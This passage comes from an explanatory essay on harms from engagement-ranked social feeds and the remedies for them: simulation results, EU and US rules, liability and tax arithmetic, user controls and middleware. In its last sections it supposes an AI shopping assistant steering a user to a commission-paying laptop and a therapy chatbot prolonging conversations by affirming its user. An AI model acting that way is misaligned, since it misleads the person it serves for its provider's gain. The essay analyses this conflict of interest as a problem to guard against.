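|---|---|---|
| Inequality in followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality in reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
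| Followers of the most followed user | 203 | 56 |

Popularity ranking therefore caused much of the inequality, but far from all of it. Removing the ranking didn't make users more willing to follow the other party, so their own choices better explain the separation between the parties. The link between extremity and influence became stronger without the ranking. The researchers suggest that extreme posts stand out more against an ordinary background. Another possibility is that popularity ranking had hidden the advantage of being extreme by giving the most attention to a few lucky users of all political leanings.

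They also tried five other changes, in more drastic forms than a real platform would probably accept. Showing less-reposted posts reduced inequality by less than the chronological feed did. Showing more posts from the other party did little, because users kept engaging with their own side. Hiding follower and repost counts or hiding users' biographies barely affected any of the three problems. Favoring empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced division the most. It raised the share of cross-party links from about 8 to 13 percent and weakened the advantage of partisan users. But it also concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well, so a new objective had again selected for something its designers didn't want.

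### Four kinds of platform and two ranking rules

In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues asked whether the effect of a ranking rule depends on how posts can spread. They simulated 10,000 users on four kinds of network. Posts stay inside groups on the Reddit-like network, go to followers on the Twitter-like one, and can reach anyone on the TikTok-like one. The Facebook-like network combines groups, pages and friends. Each network used either a chronological feed or a popularity rule that put the most reshared posts first.

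Each post had a quality score from −1 to +1 that measured how informative it was. The table gives the average score of the posts users saw.

| Network | Chronological | Ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Popularity ranking improved quality on two of the networks because posts there spread through resharing, and simulated users reshared a post only if it met their own standard of quality. Several users had therefore already judged a popular post good enough to share. This result depends on users caring about quality when they share, but real people often have the social motives that Acerbi describes.

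On the TikTok-like network, every new post went to everyone's feed at once, and each feed held ten posts. The first posts filled the feeds and collected reshares. Later posts had no reshares, so they could not displace the earlier ones. Only 0.2 percent of posts (about nine of roughly 4,500) were ever seen by anyone, compared with 16.9 percent (about 750) with the chronological feed.

These results look more like chance than selection for attention. Average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 over ten runs, depending on which posts came first, while with the chronological feed the highest and lowest runs were only 0.083 apart. If the network had selected posts for some appealing trait, repeated runs should have ended with similar winners. Early variants of the copied Facebook texts could also get far ahead without better wording.

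Saeed and colleagues conclude that a platform's structure may matter more than its ranking rule. But the TikTok-like structure didn't lower quality by itself. Quality was 0.382 with a chronological feed, and fell only when the researchers combined that structure with popularity ranking. A company chooses both the structure and the ranking rule, so it could still be responsible for the drop, though there is nothing in the model to suggest that it would profit from it.

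The simulated rule is also much cruder than TikTok's, because it doesn't account for each user's tastes and never retires old posts. A trial described in the AEA RCT Registry is designed to study attention when posts drop out within 48 hours. It will compare parallel feeds to see whether the same posts do best in each, which should help separate the effects of quality from those of luck.

### What short experiments and simulated users leave out

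Most field experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else on the service continues as before, so creators have no reason to adapt. This may be why the Bluesky participants didn't change how they posted. These experiments therefore tend to underestimate the effects the evolutionary account predicts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts a larger reduction in polarization if a platform adopted its rankings for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to them.

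Six months is long enough for the novelty of a new feed to wear off, but probably too short for a new generation of creators to replace the old one. The browser extensions also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Volunteers who install research software may differ from other users.

In a simulation, researchers can change everyone's feed and run the experiment for as long as they like, but the users aren't real. A language model simulating a Republican may reproduce a stereotype, and Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such models introduce their own biases. Their simulation doesn't represent whether users enjoy the service, and in the model by Saeed and colleagues, users' standards of quality never change. Neither includes a company with revenue to protect, so neither can test whether a platform would knowingly accept a harm because it is profitable.

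### The accounts compared for each harm

Compulsive use is the hardest harm to judge from these experiments, because none of them measured it directly. On X, 82 percent of people who moved to the ranked feed used the service at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on wellbeing. An average can hide serious harm to a small group, and both studies concerned adults, not teenagers who can't stop scrolling. The case that platforms cause compulsive use therefore depends more on company documents and verdicts than on ranking experiments.

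| Harm | Principal–agent account | Evolutionary account |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Moderate support. Ranking increases use, which benefits the company, but these experiments don't show that the extra use is compulsive. | Weak support. A/B tests can select rules that are hard to resist, but companies choose what the tests measure. |
| Divisive content | Strong support for the effect of the objective: engagement ranking raised anger on Twitter and outrage on Bluesky. Weaker support for profit as the reason, since X gained time from less polarizing feeds. | Moderate support. Many users want attacks on their opponents, and followed accounts preserve the effects of past ranking. In one simulation, extreme users gained influence without popularity ranking. |
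| Low-quality information | Weak support. Popularity ranking lowered quality on one simulated network and raised it on two. X's ranking did cut news organizations' share of the feed from 27 to 11 percent. | Weak support. When quality collapsed in the simulation, the winners depended on timing rather than on any trait that held attention. |
| Unequal attention | Moderate support. Popularity ranking greatly increased inequality in one simulation, but there is no evidence that platforms gain from inequality itself. | Moderate support for copying as a cause, since much of the inequality remained without the ranking. Weak support for selection, because luck can produce the same pattern. |

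## Remedies that change what the platform is bound or paid to do

If a platform's objective causes harm, one remedy is to change what the company must do or how it earns money. In the earlier example, users would have been better off with a calm feed, but a lively one earned the platform 2 cents more per user per day, or $7.3 billion a year across a billion users. The company will switch only if something closes that gap.

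### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their patients and clients duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed that companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter owe similar duties to their users, and called such companies "information fiduciaries". Because the law would impose these duties, users wouldn't need the control over the platform that the ordinary law of agency requires. On a strong reading, a platform that knew the calm feed was better for its users couldn't give them the lively one just because it earned more. Balkin expects less of a social network than of a doctor, and would let it keep selling advertisements.

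Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that this duty conflicts with an existing one. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have to act for the benefit of shareholders. A doctor can usually earn a living by treating patients well, but a company that depends on advertising may lose money each time it picks the calm feed. Khan and Pozen add that the duty would not address the companies' market share or their reliance on surveillance, and they fear it would make people complacent about stronger regulation. Zuckerberg's reaction gives some support to that fear. According to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, he appeared to endorse the proposal soon after a group of Democratic senators put it into a bill.

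*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) develops at length the usual reply that directors owe shareholders only the profits the company can make lawfully. Banks and asset managers also have shareholders, yet they owe fiduciary duties to clients. If a statute made the lively feed illegal, directors who gave up $7.3 billion to comply would not be betraying their shareholders, just as directors don't when they pay for a factory chimney filter that the law requires. This answers the legal objection, but the company would still earn 2 cents more whenever it could persuade a court that the lively feed was the loyal choice.

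The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog reply to the complaint about business models in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Because this duty covers design, it would apply to the ranking rule as well as the handling of personal data. A company whose profits depended on such a conflict would have to make money another way. They see the duty as an addition to competition law and other regulation, not a replacement.

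There is little direct evidence, because no large platform has had to run its feed under a general duty of loyalty. The nearest comparison is with financial advisers on commission. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied sales of variable annuities, a retirement product, after the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, and found that sales of the high-fee versions fell by about half. That is encouraging, but an annuity's fee is printed in the contract, and no similar figure shows how much a user will regret an evening on a platform.

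A duty of loyalty also doesn't tell a platform what its users want. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a well-meaning platform that knows only what users click may build much the same feed as a greedy one. The duty of care could help by obliging the company to run surveys and act on them. On the evolutionary account, posts attacking the other side might keep spreading even on a perfectly loyal platform, because users in Milli and colleagues' audit asked for them. The platform would also owe no loyalty to citizens who never open the app.

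### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, regulates recommenders directly. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which main parameters their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. They must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and people's health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

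Disclosure alone leaves the platform free to choose any weights. The option without profiling is also weaker than it sounds, because that feed needn't be chronological. A feed of the most reshared posts in the country uses no personal profile and still ranks by engagement.

The duty to assess and reduce risk has been the most important of the three for addictive design. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and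 entirely meritless".

In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, finding that Meta had ignored available information about how long minors used the apps at night and that teenagers could easily dismiss the time-management tools. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, the Commission suggested changes that included turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making recommendations less focused on engagement. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid thought American law prevented him from ordering such changes.

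On 6 November, the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the "For You" feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects where such repetition can do harm. The duty to assess risk applies even if nobody at TikTok intended the repetition. In this respect it suits the evolutionary account better than a duty of loyalty does, since it makes the platform look for effects that nobody planned.

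After these findings, the companies can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. The process is slow. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach a preliminary view.

### The proposed rules on addictive design

In autumn 2026, the Commission also proposed two new laws, the KIDS Act for minors and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers generally. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

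The KIDS Act is the stricter of the two. For users under 18, it would ban infinite scroll without stopping points, notifications during sleeping hours, and profiling-based feeds that draw minors into rabbit holes. Very large platforms would have to submit a plan to the Commission and an independent auditor showing that their services are safe by design, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*. This addresses what Arrow called hidden information by shifting the burden of proof to the company, which holds nearly all the data about its feed.

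The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would require companies to let adults turn off autoplay, endless content, streaks and notifications unrelated to their own activity. This would apply if a company intends a service's design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. The proposal doesn't define when use becomes compulsive or excessive. But National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out that a company's own records may show what it could foresee, since a company that has tested and refined a feature to increase time spent would struggle to deny that it could foresee the result.

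A platform might use the evolutionary account as a defense, saying that its feed evolved through thousands of A/B tests and that nobody designed it to be compulsive. Under a foreseeability rule, those A/B tests would count against it. But the rule may also reward companies for not measuring compulsive use.

The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could therefore break consumer law by distorting a user's decision to keep scrolling, even if she never buys anything.

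Critics think an off switch asks too much of users. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt complained that hiding it in the settings once again leaves the responsibility with the user, and her Social Democratic group wants non-personalized recommendations to be the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with a far-sighted side and an impulsive side helps show when the criticism is right. When a user turns off autoplay on Sunday morning, her far-sighted side is trying to bind her impulsive side for the week, but the impulsive side will win if she can turn autoplay back on with one tap at midnight.

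The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That figure covers the whole proposal, which also deals with subscription traps and misleading prices, so it doesn't show what the off switch would achieve.

According to the evolutionary account, these rules would leave two gaps. First, turning off autoplay doesn't change the order of posts, so creators would still make whatever ranks well. Second, platforms tend to find substitutes through testing, even if their engineers don't intend to evade the rules. If a platform loses 5 minutes a day per user when it gives up autoplay, its engineers might test 100 permitted changes to make up the loss. Some may work by making each video end on a question that the next one answers.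 The Digital Fairness Act bans any conduct that undermines compliance with its rules, but a regulator would have to notice the substitute and show that it has that effect.

Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches, and that the law would apply 12 months after coming into force.

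### American laws on addictive feeds

California and New York passed laws against "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024. Broadly, both laws define such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using data about the user or her device. A platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed, but not to show her posts from accounts she follows in chronological order. The definition is easy to apply because it doesn't mention addiction, but it therefore covers personalized feeds of school lessons and misses chronological feeds that keep children from sleeping.

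NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law under the First Amendment. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the region let the restrictions on feeds stand for the time being. It reasoned that whether a feed expresses the company's own views depends on how the feed works, so NetChoice couldn't defeat the law for all feeds at once. But the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. New York's law depends on detailed rules from the state's attorney general, who proposed them that month.

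The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, but it left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. The more a company's employees decide what a feed should favor, the stronger its free speech claim, but the harder it is to deny responsibility for the result. X now leaves relevance to a trained model, which might help it deny that it chose a harmful feed but would weaken an argument that the feed is its own speech. The weights its employees still set would strengthen the speech argument and make the denial harder.

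The experiments with chronological feeds give little idea of whether these laws would work, because none measured compulsive use by teenagers, which the laws are meant to reduce. Teenagers who already follow accounts that a ranked feed showed them, as the X users did, will also still see many posts from those accounts in a chronological feed.

### How damages change the calculation

Liability works by making the company pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a feature brings in an extra $10 a year from each teenager, and each year it seriously harms one teenager in a thousand, at an average loss of $50,000 (these numbers are invented). The harm comes to $50 per teenager, five times the revenue. A company that had to pay for all of it would drop the feature. But most victims never sue, and some who do sue lose:

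expected liability = chance of harm × loss × share of losses the company pays

| Share of losses the company pays | Expected liability per teenager | Extra revenue | Keep the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $10 | Yes |
| 20% | $10 | $10 | No difference |
| 40% | $20 | $10 | No |

Punitive damages can make up for victims who don't sue. If every successful plaintiff received double, as the jury recommended for K.G.M., the company would drop the feature once more than 10 percent, rather than 20 percent, of losses led to a successful claim.

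A company changes its behavior to avoid future payments, not because of money it has already agreed to pay. After Meta has paid the states $17 billion, the lively feed still earns 2 cents more than the calm one. The settlement affects Meta's choice between the two feeds only through the design changes Meta accepted, or if Meta expects to pay again.

The same arithmetic applies to fines. The maximum fine, 6 percent of annual revenue, would cost Meta about $12 billion at its 2025 revenue. Suppose a design adds 1 percent a year to the company's revenue, and the company sees an even chance of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine is then 3 percent of a year's revenue. If the case lasts four years, keeping the design brings in 4 percent, so the company gains by waiting. Faster decisions would help as much as larger fines, because if the case took two years, keeping the design would bring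 in only 2 percent, less than the expected fine.

A general standard such as negligence, unlike a list of banned features, also covers features nobody has invented yet. But it requires a victim who can trace her harm to the company. A voter who thinks that years of outraged posts have damaged her country's politics couldn't show that X's ranking rule was a substantial factor in any loss of her own. On the evolutionary account, liability will also select among designs. Companies will drop features that lose in court and keep those that hold attention just as well but cause harm that is harder to prove.

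### Subscriptions and advertising taxes

A government could try to make engagement-optimized feeds less profitable instead of punishing platforms for them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, partly to encourage platforms to make money in other ways.

Such a tax wouldn't by itself make the calm feed more profitable than the lively one. At 50 percent, the platform keeps 6 cents from the lively feed instead of 12, and 5 cents from the calm one instead of 10. The lively feed would still earn more at any rate below 100 percent. But the 50 percent tax halves the gap, so a smaller fine could close it. To make the calm feed more profitable on its own, a tax would have to fall more heavily on the lively feed, for example by charging the platform for each minute of use beyond a daily limit. A tax on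 only targeted advertising might lead the platform to keep the lively feed and sell untargeted advertisements in it.

The tax could still push companies toward subscriptions. Suppose a user would pay 8 cents a day for a calm feed without advertisements, while the platform earns 12 cents a day from showing her advertisements in the lively feed. The subscription would be more profitable once the tax took more than a third of the advertising revenue. Users who can't or won't pay would stay with the lively feed, so the remedy would mainly help those with money to spare.

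A formal model gives a reason to expect subscriptions to improve a feed. In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim model companies that can make a service more addictive, which lowers what users gain from joining but raises the attention they give it once they have joined. They find that a platform may choose a less addictive design if it can charge users. The intuition is that a fee depends on what the service is worth to a user when she decides whether to join, whereas advertising revenue depends on how much attention she gives it afterward.

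A subscription service still gains from more use, but it gains most when light users watch more. Suppose a subscriber who watches 2 hours a month has a 70 percent chance of renewing her $10 subscription. At 10 hours the chance is 90 percent, and at 60 hours it is 91 percent.

| | Subscription: gain per extra hour | Advertising: gain per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 hours a month | 25 cents | 10 cents |
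| From 10 to 60 hours a month | 0.2 cents | 10 cents |

A subscription service has more reason than an ad-funded one to attract light users, and almost no reason to keep heavy users watching late into the night. This is the right incentive for reducing compulsive use, as long as the company judges its A/B tests by renewals rather than average viewing time.

A subscription that only removes advertisements may leave the ranking rule unchanged, since running one rule for everybody costs less than running two. Even a company with nothing to sell can fill a feed with outrage if it ranks by engagement, as the Bluesky experiment showed. And if subscribers share posts with one another, the posts they most like to share will still multiply.

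### Binding one company or all of them

All these remedies depend on what rival platforms do. Suppose a user divides an hour every evening between two platforms according to how long an average item on each holds her attention. Both show the mix of items A and B from the earlier example, in which B filled two-thirds of the slots. A law then requires the first platform to show only A.

| | Minutes on the first platform | Minutes on the second platform | Total minutes spent on B |
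|---|---|---|---|
| Neither platform bound | 30 | 30 | 51 |
| First platform bound | 19 | 41 | 34 |
| Both platforms bound | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the law binds only one of the two platforms, the time she spends on B falls by only a third, because she moves some of her evening to the other platform. The bound platform also loses more than a third of its minutes, which gives it a strong reason to oppose the law. If the law binds both, neither loses time to the other, though she may use both less and sleep more.

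Meta seems to have had this problem in mind when it made part of its payment to the states depend on similar agreements by TikTok and YouTube. The limits on teenagers' use in New Mexico apply only to Meta, so teenagers could spend some of those hours on TikTok and YouTube instead. The Commission says that companies that follow the rules shouldn't be undercut by competitors that cut corners, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. The DSA's duties to assess risk and offer a feed without profiling apply only to very large platforms, so some users could move to smaller ones.

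More competition wouldn't remove the need for a common rule. Ichihashi and Kim find that when attention is scarce, more competitors can make every platform more addictive, because each tries to take users' time from the others. Limiting how long people can use a platform can reverse this and leave users better off. Cooper and Arnao are more hopeful about competition, but they list rules against manipulative design alongside antitrust enforcement.

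If a rule makes every platform give up autoplay, none of them loses users to a competitor that keeps it. Selection among companies continues, however, on everything the rule doesn't cover. If it doesn't cover ranking, the platform with the most gripping feed will still draw users' time away from the others, and creators will still study what its ranking rewards.

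## Remedies that give users control or an agent of their own

Laws, fines and taxes act on the company, but users can also try to change their own feeds by withholding clicks, adjusting settings or letting someone else choose the posts. The platform's recommender still optimizes for engagement, so the results depend on how far users can steer it.

### Training the feed alone

A user may skip a video partly to train the recommender, giving up a little now for a better feed later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this sacrifice is worthwhile. The user again has a far-sighted side, which decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive side, which determines how long she stays. Each type of user leads by committing to a strategy, such as "skip most celebrity videos", and the algorithm follows. Given these strategies, it infers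 from each session which type of user it probably has and shows whatever should produce the most engagement.

In the earlier example, item A holds the user for 3 minutes and is worth 2 to her, while item C holds her for 6 minutes and is worth a little less than A. If she opens everything, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will show her C rather than A. For it to show her A instead, she has to open C less than half the time while still always opening A, so that C holds her for less than 3 minutes on average.

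Each skip costs her whatever C was worth. If C is worth 1.8, she loses 1.8 by skipping it and gains 0.2 from each A she gets afterward. She breaks even after nine more items, or ten counting the one she skipped. When the algorithm would otherwise start with C, steering pays only if she looks further ahead than this:

critical horizon = value of A / (value of A − value of C)

A user who plans less far ahead opens C every time, and the algorithm keeps showing it. Although she moved first, she ends up serving the algorithm's objective.

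Shirali then adds a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. The user can now press it and still open nearly half of the Cs, so she gives up less to send the message. In the table, pressing the button lowers her payoff by an assumed 0.1.

| Value of C, when A is worth 2 | Critical horizon without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 items | 1.6 items |
| 1.5 | 4 items | 2.7 items |
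| 1.8 | 10 items | 6 items |
| 1.9 | 20 items | 11.5 items |

Steering is hardest when the tempting items are nearly as good as the ones she prefers. An item with negative value causes no trouble in this model, because her far-sighted side never opens it. Autoplay makes that assumption doubtful because it opens the next video for her.

Her success also depends on other users. Suppose the algorithm optimizes only for the next item, users like her skip every C, and everyone else skips every A. It then starts a session with A only if more than two-thirds of users are like her, because C gets twice as many minutes from each person who opens it. If she is in the minority, she has to start every session by skipping a C. A real platform keeps her history from one day to the next, which should make steering easier. But Shirali also assumes she knows what every item is worth to her, which should make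 steering look easier than it is.

### Boosting posts together

People also try to change one another's feeds. In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. For example, readers on TikTok have organized to promote books by marginalized authors.

According to the paper, this can happen because many recommenders predict one person's tastes from other people's and keep only the strongest patterns in the ratings. Suppose 100 people rate a bestseller 5 and every other book 0, while 4 people give a 5 only to a history of rye bread. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the rating times the square root of the number of people, so it is 50 for the bestseller and 10 for the rye book. If the recommender drops every pattern weaker than 15, it offers the four rye enthusiasts the bestseller,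 which is worth nothing to them.

Now 25 of the bestseller's readers agree to rate the rye book 4, although it doesn't interest them. The weaker pattern's strength rises to 19.5, so the recommender keeps it. The four enthusiasts get their book, the 25 still get the bestseller because they rate it higher, and nobody is worse off. The protest also raises the platform's engagement, which the paper measures as the sum of all ratings, by 19 percent, from 520 to 620.

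The protest can also be too big. If all 100 readers of the bestseller rated the rye book 4, the weaker pattern's strength would fall to 7.8, because liking rye would look like part of liking the bestseller. The paper gives an algorithm for finding a rating that works, but to use it the group has to know or estimate a lot about everyone's tastes and about the recommender.

A simulation with data from Goodreads, a site for readers, suggests that less precise coordination can succeed too. When most mainstream readers boosted ten niche books, recommendations improved for the readers who wanted those books, with little loss of accuracy overall.

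The platform's gain comes partly from how the model counts engagement. The model adds the protesters' ratings to the total, but someone who watches a video to boost it has less time for other videos. If boosting only replaced other viewing, the platform would gain little but still lose nothing, so this kind of protest gives it no reason to change its ranking rule.

### Controls that platforms offer

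In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). The feature lists the topics the system has inferred a user likes and lets her change them. It covered only Reels, Instagram's short videos, at first and reached the main feed in June 2026.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the reasoning for giving users more say over their feeds in a post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. People used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but this lost much of its effect as recommended posts took over. Ranking systems represented users' interests as numbers that nobody could interpret, and language models can now describe those interests in words. Mosseri thinks giving users more say is in the company's interest.

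The company still decides what users can ask for. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* found that the system adjusted quickly to a new topic but didn't accept requests for fewer advertisements. When the feature reached the main feed, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) pointed out that users also couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

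Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets users privately ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users*. An earlier version used public posts and lasted three days. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, said that engaging with the results would train the main algorithm to keep showing them, as Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports. What users do during a request can therefore affect their feeds after it expires. For example, a user who asks for less politics but taps on the political posts that remain may see more of them once the request ends.

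The number of people who use these tools isn't public. Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* predicts that most people won't bother with Instagram's controls, but gives no figures.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on whether such controls work. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, they gave automated TikTok accounts identical viewing histories, made up of cooking videos in one test, and then had the accounts behave differently.

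| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share on an account with no such history. "Not Interested" therefore works, at least while a user keeps pressing it. But TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, which in Shirali's model means that pressing it takes more effort. If that effort were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the critical horizon for a C worth 1.8 would rise from 6 items to 8.

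Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching their old topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, cooking came back in all five runs, fitness in four and sports betting in two. Topics came back less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested". The researchers call this return to a topic a relapse, but someone who watches cooking videos again may want them again. TikTok can't distinguish that person from someone who is trying to give them up, unless it asks or treats the earlier request as still in force.

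A chronological feed is a blunter control. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this while Australia was consulting on whether to force platforms to offer one, so he had a reason to stress the drawbacks. His claim about satisfaction is compatible with Milli and colleagues' audit, in which Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall. If his claim about engagement is right, Instagram has a strong reason to make the option hard to find.

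### Feeds made by third parties

Users could instead get their ranking from someone other than the platform. Middleware is third-party software that takes over tasks such as ranking or moderation, so people can choose among providers. For example, a news organization might offer a fact-checked feed, and another provider might offer a family-friendly one.

Some tools give users control without the platform's help by rearranging a feed in the user's browser. An extension described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) orders tweets by values the user says she holds. But it takes those tweets from Twitter's "For You" timeline, so it can't show her anything that engagement ranking has already left out. Participants in Stray and colleagues' browser experiment liked the new rankings, which expert judges had chosen through a competition, slightly less than their usual feeds.

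Bluesky goes further by letting anyone build a feed from posts across the network and offer it to everyone else, which it has done since 2023. The default feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so users have to seek out the alternatives. *Bluesky* (2024), an early study of the network, found that about 139,000 of 5 million users, just under 3 percent, had liked at least one custom feed. Actual use may be higher, because likes are public but the feeds people pin to their home screens are not.

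*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 88,302 custom feeds with usable data by January 2026. About 44 percent had no likes, and the median among the rest was 3. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes. In nearly four-fifths of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts.

Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who make feeds. Most used ready-made tools that pick out posts containing certain words, and some didn't fully understand the search patterns they had written. The feed makers are unpaid hobbyists who pay for hosting and other costs themselves, and they lack the detailed records of user behavior that Bluesky keeps. A feed that matches keywords can't learn what keeps a particular user scrolling past midnight or which bread videos she would be glad to have seen.

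The Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues suggests that a different feed can please users more than an engagement-ranked one. But the researchers assigned the feeds, so the result doesn't show that users would find and choose such a feed on their own.

### An assistant that buys a laptop

Instead of choosing a feed, a user might have an AI assistant choose individual items for her. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* expects this mainly for transactions, such as buying a product or booking a hotel. The user still gets the product if an assistant buys it for her. On social feeds, an assistant could filter and schedule what she sees, but she would have to watch the videos herself to get anything out of them.

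The paper describes three relations. The one between human and platform changes little. If the baker shops for a laptop on a store's website herself, the store can still use attractive photographs and time-limited offers to get her to buy.

Such tactics matter less when a user's assistant deals with the platform for her. The assistant can send the same requirements to three shops and compare the offers, which no single shop would do for her. But a shop may infer from detailed requirements how much she would pay, and sellers may adjust their product data to pass the assistant's checks, for example by listing a battery life measured with the screen almost dark.

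Between human and agent, the danger is a vague request. If the baker asks for "a reliable laptop for work", the assistant may pick the cheapest one with decent reviews. She forgot to mention that she carries it to market every Saturday. Suppose the shops make these offers (the numbers are invented):

| | Price | Weight | Battery life | Value to her, minus the price | Commission to the assistant's provider |
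|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | $600 | 2.1 kg | 7 hours | $50 | $10 |
| Second shop | $950 | 1.1 kg | 17 hours | $300 | $0 |
| Third shop | $940 | 1.15 kg | 16 hours | $240 | $40 |

With the vague request, the assistant buys the first laptop and she loses $250 compared with the best choice. If it first asks how she will use the laptop, it can look for one that weighs less than 1.2 kg and runs for at least 16 hours. A loyal assistant then has to choose between the second and third laptops, and it picks the second if it has understood her well.

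### Who pays the assistant

The position paper assumes that the assistant acts only for its user, but the company that provides it may have other interests. If that company keeps commissions, it earns $40 by steering the baker to the third laptop, and she ends up $60 worse off. The laptop meets every requirement she gave, so checking the purchase against her request wouldn't reveal the problem. She would have to know which offers the assistant rejected and why. This is the hidden information that Arrow described.

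An auditor could run the same request with the commissions removed and see whether the choice changed. *Et Tu, Brute?* proposed a similar check for assistants that infer a user's wealth. The baker can't easily run the commission check herself, because she doesn't control what the provider tells the assistant about commissions.

An assistant's provider can also profit from its use. Shirali gives the example of a chatbot whose owner charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, but an engineer who needs a quick answer doesn't. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming its user's feelings may prolong the conversations while delaying her progress. In these cases, the provider has the same conflict of interest as a platform that sells advertisements by the minute.

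The same conflict can arise with middleware. One of the feed makers Zhou and colleagues interviewed runs a popular news feed that openly carries advertisements. More advertising might solve the problem of unpaid labor, but it would also give feed makers a reason to care how long people scroll.

An assistant paid a flat fee earns no commission and gains nothing from a longer conversation, unless its provider uses conversation length to predict who will renew. A duty of loyalty would also be easier to justify for the assistant than for a social platform, because the baker has clearly asked the assistant to act for her.

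### What a loyal assistant still has to guess

Kleinberg and colleagues' point about the browser plugin applies equally to a loyal assistant that observes only what its user does. If the baker watches 14 bread videos an evening, the assistant may queue 14 for the next evening, although she wanted 10.

Unlike the plugin, an assistant can see her behavior across many services and ask her questions. The position paper calls for research on how short a conversation can be and still prevent serious misunderstandings. Asking is practical when she buys a laptop every few years, but not for each of several hundred posts a day. An assistant choosing posts would have to ask about her general aims and infer the rest.

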